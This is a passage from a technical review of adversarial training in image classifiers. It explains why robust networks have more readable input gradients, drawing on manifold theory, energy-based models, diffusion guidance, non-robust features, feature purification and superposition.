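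Adversarial training resembles a gradient penalty less as the bound grows. The penalty depends only on the gradient at the training image, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can exploit a loss that curves upwards farther from the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the two defences failed on different adversarial examples, and that combining them gave the most robustness on images of house numbers. Their adversarial training used a single-step attack with a bound of 0.3, which is too large for the linear approximation to be reliable.

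### Directions along the data and away from it

Natural images fill very little of pixel space. If someone picked the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random, the result would almost certainly be static. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, for example by changing the lighting or tilting the object, while moving at right angles to it adds something that natural images do not contain.

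At an image $x$ on the manifold, the directions along the surface form a flat space, the tangent space. Let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto it, and $P_x^\perp$ the matrix that keeps the rest. Srinivas and colleagues use these to define two quantities for a network output $f$. For relative off-manifold robustness, they add Gaussian noise $u$ to the image and ask how much of the output's reaction is due to the part of the noise that leaves the manifold:

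$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P_x^\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

For on-manifold gradient alignment, they measure the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold:

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

In both cases a low value is good. In the two-pixel model, both equal 0.9 before the penalty and 0 after it.

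The two quantities are also equal in general, provided the noise is small enough. The proof replaces $f(x+u)-f(x)$ by its linear approximation $\nabla f(x)^\top u$. Gaussian noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so the average of $(\nabla f(x)^\top u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves $\rho_2$.

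This equivalence is nearly a restatement, since the gradient is by definition the network's sensitivity to small changes. It is useful because it turns a question about how gradients look into one about robustness. For larger noise, it holds only under assumptions about the manifold's shape, because a long step off a sharply curved surface can land on another part of it.

Counting dimensions helps explain why an ordinary network's gradient looks like static. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and Srinivas and colleagues estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space for each image. A gradient in a random direction would have, on average, about 4% of its squared length in that tangent space.

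### The part of an image that carries the label

A gradient could lie along the data manifold and still be irrelevant to the class. For example, changing the colour of the sofa behind a dog produces another natural photograph but doesn't affect whether it shows a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest part of the image whose contents are statistically independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the background is the distractor and the animal is the signal. The signal manifold is the surface on which the signal parts of images lie.

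They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one that anybody could build with complete knowledge of how the images of each class are distributed. For equally common classes it is

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y=i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid y=j)}$$

Away from the manifold every density here is zero, so the formula is undefined there. To get round this, they assume a slightly noisy version of the data that gives every possible image some probability. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

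$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=j)$$

Every gradient on the right-hand side is a gradient of the density of real images, and Srinivas and colleagues assume these point along the data manifold. In the distractor pixels, the density's gradient has the same value $d(x)$ for every class. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side in those pixels is $d(x) - d(x) = 0$. The input gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier therefore lies on the signal manifold.

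From this they hypothesise that people find gradients recognisable if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold. However, images cannot always be divided into signal and distractor. MNIST has no useful distractor, because the background is blank and the whole digit matters. Nor would a dataset that mixed ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, because the background would help to identify the class. In such cases even an ideal classifier's gradient could cover the whole image. The signal also includes anything that happens to predict the label. If most of the horses in a training set stood under blue sky, the sky would be part of the signal for "horse", as it seems to have been for the horse-and-zebra classifier of Santurkar and colleagues.

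### Why a penalty with no preferred direction has uneven effects

Neither a gradient penalty nor an adversarial attack has any information about where the manifold is. They act on all directions alike, so it is not obvious why they should remove mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the rest of the training objective does favour some directions. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and the penalised objective becomes

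$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}_x f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}}_x f(x)\|^2\Big]$$

The training images all lie on the manifold, so the network can tell them apart only if its output changes along the manifold. The classification loss therefore limits how far the on-manifold gradient can shrink during training, but nothing limits how far the off-manifold gradient can shrink.

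This can be proved for linear models. A linear model trained with squared error and a penalty on its weights has weights that are a weighted sum of the training images, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. If the images lie in a subspace, so do the weights, and no perturbation at right angles to that subspace changes the model's output. The two-pixel classifier behaves the same way under a different loss.

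For deep networks, this explanation is only an argument. The same weights determine both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient, so training may not be able to shrink the off-manifold part without changing the other. The argument also concerns the data manifold, while the ideal gradient lies on the signal manifold, and the two can differ. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. But their argument implies that once training is strong enough to reduce sensitivity along the manifold, the training loss should rise and accuracy should fall.

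### Three regimes of robustness

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks trained in four ways: with a gradient penalty, with a penalty on output changes under random noise, on noisy images as in randomised smoothing, and with adversarial training against L2-bounded PGD attacks. They applied each method at many strengths, from negligible to extreme.

They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers (here 128) and rebuilds the image from it. The directions in which the rebuilt image changes as those numbers vary approximate the manifold's tangent space. They then perturbed test images by a fixed distance, either along this space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

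With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As the training became stronger, the off-manifold reaction fell steadily until it was smaller than the on-manifold reaction, which stayed roughly constant. At still greater strengths the on-manifold reaction fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as predicted. All the training methods produced this pattern.

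If both perturbations are small and equally long, the two reactions cross when about 96% of the squared gradient still lies off the manifold. This is because a random perturbation off the manifold is spread over 2,944 directions, compared with 128 for one along it. Once the reaction to perturbations along the manifold is the larger of the two, more of the squared gradient lies along the manifold than would be expected by chance, but most of it may still lie off it.

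Srinivas and colleagues measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. This score is unrelated to the class scores a classifier outputs. They estimated it with a diffusion model, whose denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$ estimates the clean version of an image $x$ that has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The score is then $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and compares the resulting activations.

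On CIFAR-10, the similarity between gradient and score rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 pixels square, the most robust networks also lost both accuracy and similarity. Srinivas and colleagues name three regimes:

| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold changes | Reaction to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
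|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker than on-manifold | Little changed | Still high | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Falling | Drops steeply | Lose their similarity |

More robustness does not always mean more readable gradients. Aggarwal and colleagues' results on bird photographs fit this, since their most weakly trained robust network located the birds better than their most strongly trained one. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, because beyond that point it ignores changes that alter the class. Standard robustness benchmarks do not distinguish sensitivity to those changes from sensitivity to changes that leave the class the same.

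Because nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal gradient, Srinivas and colleagues compare gradients with the score, which also lies on the data manifold. But the score covers the whole picture, including the sofa, whereas under their theory an ideal gradient should leave the sofa out. High similarity to the score is therefore evidence that a gradient lies along the data manifold, but not that it lies on the signal manifold.

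A smaller experiment addresses the signal manifold directly. Researchers placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, a design adapted from one by Shah and colleagues. The letter was the same in every picture, so it was a distractor by construction. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. The result supports the theory, but a fixed letter is far easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

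### What classification leaves undetermined

Srinivas and colleagues compared the score with the gradients of the logits, the raw class outputs that the network turns into probabilities. That choice is awkward because Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already shown, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that anyone can change a network's logit gradients at will without changing its predictions.

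Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit for class $i$. Choose any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probability of class $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

which is what it was before. Yet the gradient of every logit has changed by $\nabla_x g(x)$. By choosing $g$, a mischievous engineer could make the logit gradients show a teapot for every photograph, and accuracy on any test would stay the same. Accuracy alone therefore cannot explain what logit gradients look like.

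*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, and its heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the regions that matter for a class. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlight the upper left corner of the picture wherever the object is, while those computed from its probabilities are the same as the original network's.

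The gradients of the loss and of the log-probabilities also survive the shift. The loss gradient is $-\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the two copies of $\nabla g$ cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret have a separate trick for the loss gradient, which is to add a very fine ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope can change by up to $m\epsilon$ per pixel, which has no limit as the ripple gets finer. (A network like this would be a good example of gradient masking.)

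Adversarial training, like ordinary training, does not prevent the logit shift, because adding $g$ leaves the loss unchanged at every possible image, including every attacked one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* argues that adversarial training rules out such manipulation because its loss depends on an attack that uses the gradients, but this argument does not hold for the logit shift. Adversarial training does constrain how the log-probabilities behave near the data. In the two-pixel model, ordinary training did not constrain the weight of 3 because no training picture tested it, but attacked pictures do.

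### A classifier as a model of its images

If logit gradients are free to look like anything, it is odd that they often have some structure, and odder that they look like pictures in robust networks. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the logits as a description of the images themselves. Define a joint probability for images and labels by

$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total equal 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this gives back exactly the probabilities the classifier already outputs, so every classifier of this type contains an implicit density, a model of which images are likely. If the classes are equally common, then

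$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

because $Z$ does not depend on the image. The logit gradient is the score of the implicit density for that class. The shift by $g$ now has a simple meaning: it multiplies the density of each image by $e^{g(x)}$ and leaves the probability of each label given the image alone. Classification fixes how the labels divide up each image's probability but not how probable the image is in the first place.

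Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that logit gradients look meaningful to the extent that the implicit density resembles the true one. To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with different extra terms in the loss. These were score matching, which pulls the gradient of the implicit log-density towards that of the data's log-density; anti-score-matching, which pushes the two gradients apart; and a plain gradient penalty. They then generated images from each network by following the logit gradient from random starting points, and checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned them to the intended class.

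| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The gradients followed roughly the same order, with clear structure in the last two networks and the most noise in the one trained with anti-score-matching. None of the generated images looked realistic. The ordinary network's implicit density was also badly wrong in one respect, because it was higher for noisy versions of real images than for the images themselves.

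The success of the gradient penalty surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, who had not designed it to model the data. Part of the reason may lie in the score-matching objective. After integration by parts it is the average of

$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|_2^2$$

and the right-hand term is itself a gradient penalty. The other term measures curvature, and minimising it makes the log-density peak at the training images. They conjectured that adversarial training has similar effects but left the proof to others. Nor could they explain why ordinary training should give a density that resembles the data at all.

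This account and the later one are compatible because they apply to different gradients, as the formula for the Bayes-optimal classifier shows. If gradients are readable because they match the density of the data, they should show the whole picture, but if they are readable because they lie on the signal manifold, they should show only the parts that matter for the class. The gradient of a logit is the score of one class, including the distractor. The gradient of a log-probability is that score minus the average score over all classes, which cancels the distractor. In an ideal network whose logits match the true density, the logit gradient would show the dog on its sofa, and the sofa would be absent from the log-probability gradient.

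### Energy and adversarial examples

Another way to write the implicit density is in terms of energy, a number that is low where the model considers an image likely. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set out the two formulas that matter:

$$E(x,y) = -f_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

The energy $E(x,y)$ measures how badly an image and a label fit together, and the energy $E(x)$ measures how unlikely the image is under any label. The cross-entropy loss is the difference $E(x,y) - E(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, so an attack that raises the loss raises $E(x,y)$ relative to $E(x)$. Adversarial training reduces this difference again, which leaves the energy fairly flat around each real image.

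*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a PGD attack changes the energy of CIFAR-10 images. The average change was 10.18 in an ordinary network, whose accuracy under the attack was 0.06%, and 1.46 in an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy was 55.08%. Smaller energy changes are partly bound to accompany higher accuracy, since a successful attack works mostly by raising $E(x,y)$. The paper also found that adversarial training left a wide energy gap between real images and images generated by the network, which suggests that it models the immediate surroundings of real images well but the rest of pixel space poorly. Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, showed that adversarial training of a two-class network learns the data's support, which is the region where images occur, rather than how common each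 image is within it. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) extends the energy-based explanation to networks trained without labels.

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier trained to fit both the labels and the images. Since $\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, its training adds the log-density of the images to the usual objective. Each round lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates itself. It generates them by following the gradient of the energy downhill with some random noise $\omega$ at each step:

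$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \omega$$

The sampler works almost like an adversarial attack in reverse. It moves from noise toward images to which the model assigns high probability, whereas PGD moves from a real image toward inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Chang Ortega and colleagues used JEMs to find out whether modelling the images makes a network more like people. They trained 11 versions of one design, with weights on the generative part of the objective from 0 (a pure classifier) to 1 (a pure image model), and compared them with people on six tests. One test checked whether the network relied on the same regions of a photograph that people had clicked on as informative. On all six, an intermediate mixture agreed best with people. These networks had no adversarial training, so the result is about the value of a density model in general. It suggests that learning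 the density is useful only while the network still has to tell classes apart.

### Training for classification, robustness and generation together

JEMs are somewhat more robust than ordinary classifiers, but not by much. The original version kept 4.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, and later versions did better. Their own method, EB-JDAT, adds adversarial examples to the model. Each round has three parts:

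1. Generate images from noise, then lower the energy of real images and raise that of the generated ones, as in a JEM.
2. Starting from real images, search within the bound for nearby images with high energy, and change the weights to close the gap in energy between these and the originals.
3. Train the network to classify the attacked images correctly.

Their best version classified 90.37% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 66.12% under AutoAttack with a bound of 8/255. That is better than the adversarially trained networks of the same size they compared it with, but below the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack without adapting it to their defence, so a tailored attack might lower the 66.12%. Its generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 27.42, where lower is better. The best image generator among the JEMs scored 17.38 but was only 29.63% accurate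 under AutoAttack.

In an ablation on a slightly weaker version, nearly all of the improvement in generation came from step 2, which evens out the energy around real images. With step 3 alone, which is adversarial training, the FID was 173.53 and training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding step 2 lowered the FID to 42.57 and prevented the collapse. Adding step 1 as well, which models the images explicitly, lowered it only to 39.67.

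The figure of 173.53 probably makes adversarial training look worse than it is, because image quality depends heavily on where the sampler starts. For another energy-based robust classifier, Jiang and colleagues report an FID of 177.92 from their own starting points and 30.74 from those its designers had used. Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a plain adversarially trained network by starting from seeds with each class's average colours.

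The sampler is a weak point of JEMs too, because it makes training unstable. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with adversarial training, so the same kind of procedure teaches the network to resist attacks and to generate images. With this change, the model became the first hybrid of its kind to work with ImageNet pictures 256 pixels square. As a generator, it matched VAR-d16, which generates a picture at successively higher resolutions, and beat two well-known diffusion models. It can also produce counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of a photograph that show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

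### Using classifiers to guide image generators

A less demanding use of robust gradients is to steer a separate generator, such as a diffusion model. In classifier guidance, each denoising step also moves the unfinished picture $x_t$ towards the class the user asked for, by shifting the mean $\mu$ of the next step:

$$\mu' = \mu + s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the variance of the step and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The shift depends on a log-probability gradient, so its quality depends on the off-manifold components that ordinary training does not remove.

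*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* trained a special classifier to guide the generator, because unfinished pictures are full of noise. For each training image, it added a random amount of noise and then ran up to seven steps of PGD with an L2 bound of 0.5. It stopped the attack as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, because a full attack on top of heavy noise could have overwhelmed the classifier early in training. On ImageNet at 128 pixels square, the generator had an FID of 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary guide and 2.85 with the robust one. The robust guide's pictures were more faithful but less varied. People who compared 200 pairs of pictures preferred the robust guide's in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary guide's in 32.4%.

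This advantage is real but modest. The ordinary guide had also been trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients somewhat more readable, so the comparison understates the difference between a robust classifier and one with no protection. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, studied classifiers trained only on clean images. On photographs of faces, such a classifier's accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the process of adding noise, and its gradient changed erratically from one step to the next.

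They steadied the gradient without retraining the classifier. First they had the diffusion model estimate the finished picture at each step, and gave the classifier that estimate instead of the noisy picture. Then they replaced each gradient $g_t$ with a running average, $\nu_t = \beta\nu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$, where $\nu_{t-1}$ is the average from the step before. With $\beta = 0.99$, the averaged gradient was about as stable as that of a classifier trained on noisy images, at least over the less noisy half of the process. The result shows that averaging can replace some of what robust training does, although a stable gradient is not necessarily one that people can read.

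*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between a robust classifier's gradient and a learned score. The researchers used a flow model, a generator that moves noise towards pictures along smooth paths. Because these paths are imperfect, they also ran the model backwards from real images to find the paths that would have ended there. They then trained a classifier to tell points on the two kinds of path apart, and used its gradient to nudge new pictures onto the better paths. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections no longer gave consistent improvements.

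They also trained a network to estimate the score of the better paths directly. A single correction with that network gave an FID of 3.45 and needed one pass through the network, while the classifier needed two. The robust classifier's gradient was a good substitute for the score, but the score worked slightly better.

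## How adversarial training changes the features a network learns

An input gradient combines the effects of a whole network into one image, so it reveals little about what adversarial training has changed inside. Researchers have three main accounts of that change. In the first, the network stops using patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. In the second, adversarial training removes small impurities from features the network already has. In the third, it reduces interference between features that share the same neurons. Any of these changes could make gradients more readable, but the accounts differ on what an ordinary network learns and what adversarial training removes.

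### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In the two-pixel example, the weight that made the classifier easy to fool was useless, because its pixel was 0 in every picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real networks, by contrast, are often vulnerable because they learn patterns that are good evidence for the label but that an attacker can exploit. If accuracy is the only goal, a network should learn these patterns.

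They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

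A non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness but not for robustness. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises any feature that an attacker can manipulate to indicate the wrong label.

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. For each CIFAR-10 photograph $x$, they altered an unrelated photograph, as Engstrom and colleagues did, until its representation in an adversarially trained (robust) network matched that of $x$. They then gave the altered photograph the label of $x$. Any pattern that the robust network ignores still comes from the unrelated photograph, so it no longer predicts the label. They trained a new network on the altered photographs in the ordinary way and tested it on real ones. As a control, they repeated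 the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 bound 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

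The new network was not trained on attacked images, yet it was far more robust than one trained on the original photographs. So vulnerability depends on the data as well as on how the network learns. The gap between 48.20% and 82.48% is still large, partly because rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. A version of the network trained on pictures rebuilt from noise had 48.27% robust accuracy on real test photographs and 62.49% on rebuilt ones.

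This shows that removing some patterns makes a network more robust, but not that those patterns were any use. For that, Ilyas and colleagues built a data set in which only non-robust features matched the labels:

1. For each image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
2. Run PGD within a small L2 bound (0.5 for CIFAR-10) until an ordinary network assigns the image to the target class.
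3. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.

Nearly all the labels in such a set look wrong to a person. For example, an image of a dog with an invisible perturbation is labelled "frog". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
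| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks must have learned something true about frogs from the perturbations in the pictures of dogs.

The version with random targets has a weakness. An attack towards "frog" might make a picture very slightly more frog-like in a robust way, and Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. The next-class version avoids the problem, because a network that relied on visible content would learn to call every real dog a frog. That did happen when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network. The new network then gave 65.5% of test images the label of the next class and got only 5.8% right. (Menn and colleagues, who averaged perturbations over many networks, read the relabelling experiment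 differently.)

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. But non-robust features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist.

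Their account also yields a prediction about gradients, in a case simple enough to solve almost exactly. Suppose the images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier answers by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its input gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Training against L2-bounded attacks leaves $\mu$ unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with

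$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is very large for a tiny bound and shrinks as the bound grows.

Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.2)$, with standard deviations of 1 for the first pixel and 0.05 for the second. The second pixel separates the classes almost perfectly, but a change of 0.2 erases the difference. The ordinary gradient is $(1, 80)$, which is 78 degrees away from the line joining the two class means. With $\lambda = 2$, the robust gradient is about $(0.54, 0.37)$, which is 24 degrees away. Robust training makes the gradient look more like the visible difference between the classes by giving less weight to the more reliable pixel.

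### Small impurities in each neuron

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) looked at the weights of individual neurons. They argue that most of what an ordinary network learns is already robust, but that each neuron also picks up a faint mixture of all the other features. Adversarial training removes this mixture and leaves the rest of the neuron nearly unchanged.

They prove this for an idealised kind of data called sparse coding, in which each image combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary:

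$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\big(\langle w^\star, z\rangle\big)$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal patterns, $z$ lists how much of each pattern the image contains, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, with $k < \sqrt{d}$. The entries are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The label depends on a weighted sum of all the entries, with weights $w^\star$ of similar size. The network has two layers of ReLU units. Gradient descent adjusts only the hidden weights, while the output weights stay fixed and the biases follow a preset schedule.

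After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, ignoring constants:

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The neuron has learned one dictionary pattern, $M_j$, along with a tiny amount of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small additions a dense mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, an image contains 28 of them, and every entry of $w^\star$ is 1 or $-1$. Each unwanted pattern then has a weight of 0.0028. On a typical image of length 1, the 28 contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the mixture changes the neuron's input by about 0.0028. But a perturbation of length 1 that contains all 10,000 patterns, with signs chosen to match those of the weights, changes it by 0.28, a hundred times as much. Natural images never contain such a combination, so the mixture does almost no harm unless someone attacks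 the network.

The mixture arises because gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. The sum of all the patterns, weighted by $w^\star$, correlates with the label, so each step adds a little of that sum to the weights. Training on unaltered images does not remove it. Even a network that starts with perfectly clean neurons picks up the mixture if ordinary training continues.

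The theorem applies when $d$ is large and the number of training images grows as a power of $d$. Ordinary training gives almost perfect accuracy on new images but almost zero accuracy under perturbations of L2 length slightly below $1/\sqrt{k}$. Unlimited data, longer training and a penalty on large weights do not help. Adversarial training that continues from the same weights, even with a single-step attack, makes the network almost perfectly accurate against every perturbation up to about that length, and it changes the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size. Before adversarial training, one perturbation direction fools the network whatever its random starting weights. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, without assuming that the networks share a design.

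Purification makes gradients more readable. In this kind of network, the input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights. Each active neuron contributes its own pattern plus a mixture that is nearly the same for all of them, so the mixtures add up and obscure the patterns. Removing the mixtures leaves a sum of a few patterns that natural images contain.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. They changed random images to raise the activation of single neurons deep inside a ResNet. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they got recognisable shapes from adversarially trained networks and mostly meaningless textures from ordinary ones. One neuron produced a car mixed with other patterns before adversarial training and a much cleaner car afterwards. They also found that it takes many of a robust network's features to reproduce a perturbation made against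 an ordinary network, but fewer to reproduce one made against a robust network. The perturbations against robust networks also looked more like photographs.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran a more direct test on ResNet-34. They trained the network adversarially, froze the layers below a chosen one and reset the others to random weights. Ordinary training of the reset layers gave more than 80% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under attack, even though the frozen layers were robust. Adversarial training then raised robust accuracy to over 42%. Most neurons in the chosen layer changed little during this last stage, and remained far from their random starting weights and from other neurons. However, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the stage as soon as accuracy reached its earlier level, because neurons might drift or swap places in a longer run, and stopping early makes small changes more likely.

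Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training neither teaches a network new robust features nor removes its non-robust ones. This appears to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, largely because the two groups use the word "feature" differently. Allen-Zhu and Li mean the weights of one neuron, whereas Ilyas and colleagues mean any function of the image. For example, the function $\langle Mw^\star, x\rangle$ adds up all the dictionary patterns with the weights that determine the label. Ilyas and colleagues would count it as a useful non-robust feature, because it correlates with the label but a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reverse it. Adversarial training can remove traces of this function from every neuron without removing any of the neurons.

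The relabelling experiment also fits this reading. In the sparse-coding model, the damaging perturbation points along $Mw^\star$, which is related to the true label, so a new network could learn something from it. Networks trained on the relabelled images did learn something that carried over to real photographs. They would not have done so if non-robust features were generally just useful robust features combined with useless non-robust ones, a possibility Goh had suggested.

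The two accounts imply different effects on accuracy. In the theorem, the dense mixture contributes almost nothing on unaltered images, so a network can lose it with almost no drop in accuracy. If robust training instead discards good evidence, accuracy should fall, and in practice it does. Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 fell from 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6% when they trained it with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, and to 73.7% when they started that training from ordinary weights. This favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues, unless the network loses accuracy because it lacks capacity.

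### Features that share dimensions

A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. It can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ of length 1 and strength $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$ gives

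$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum is interference from other features. On natural images most of the $a_i$ are 0, and the network can use its biases to suppress the remaining interference. But an attacker can change many features slightly at once. Suppose 400 features overlap with a target feature by 0.05 each. Changing the strength of each by 0.01 moves the reading of the target by $400 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.2$. The L2 length of that change is also 0.2, so it is as effective as adding 0.2 of the target itself. Such a perturbation would look like noise to a person, because the 400 features may have nothing to do with the target.

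Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could be a cause of adversarial examples. They demonstrated this in toy models, where researchers know the true features and can measure superposition exactly.

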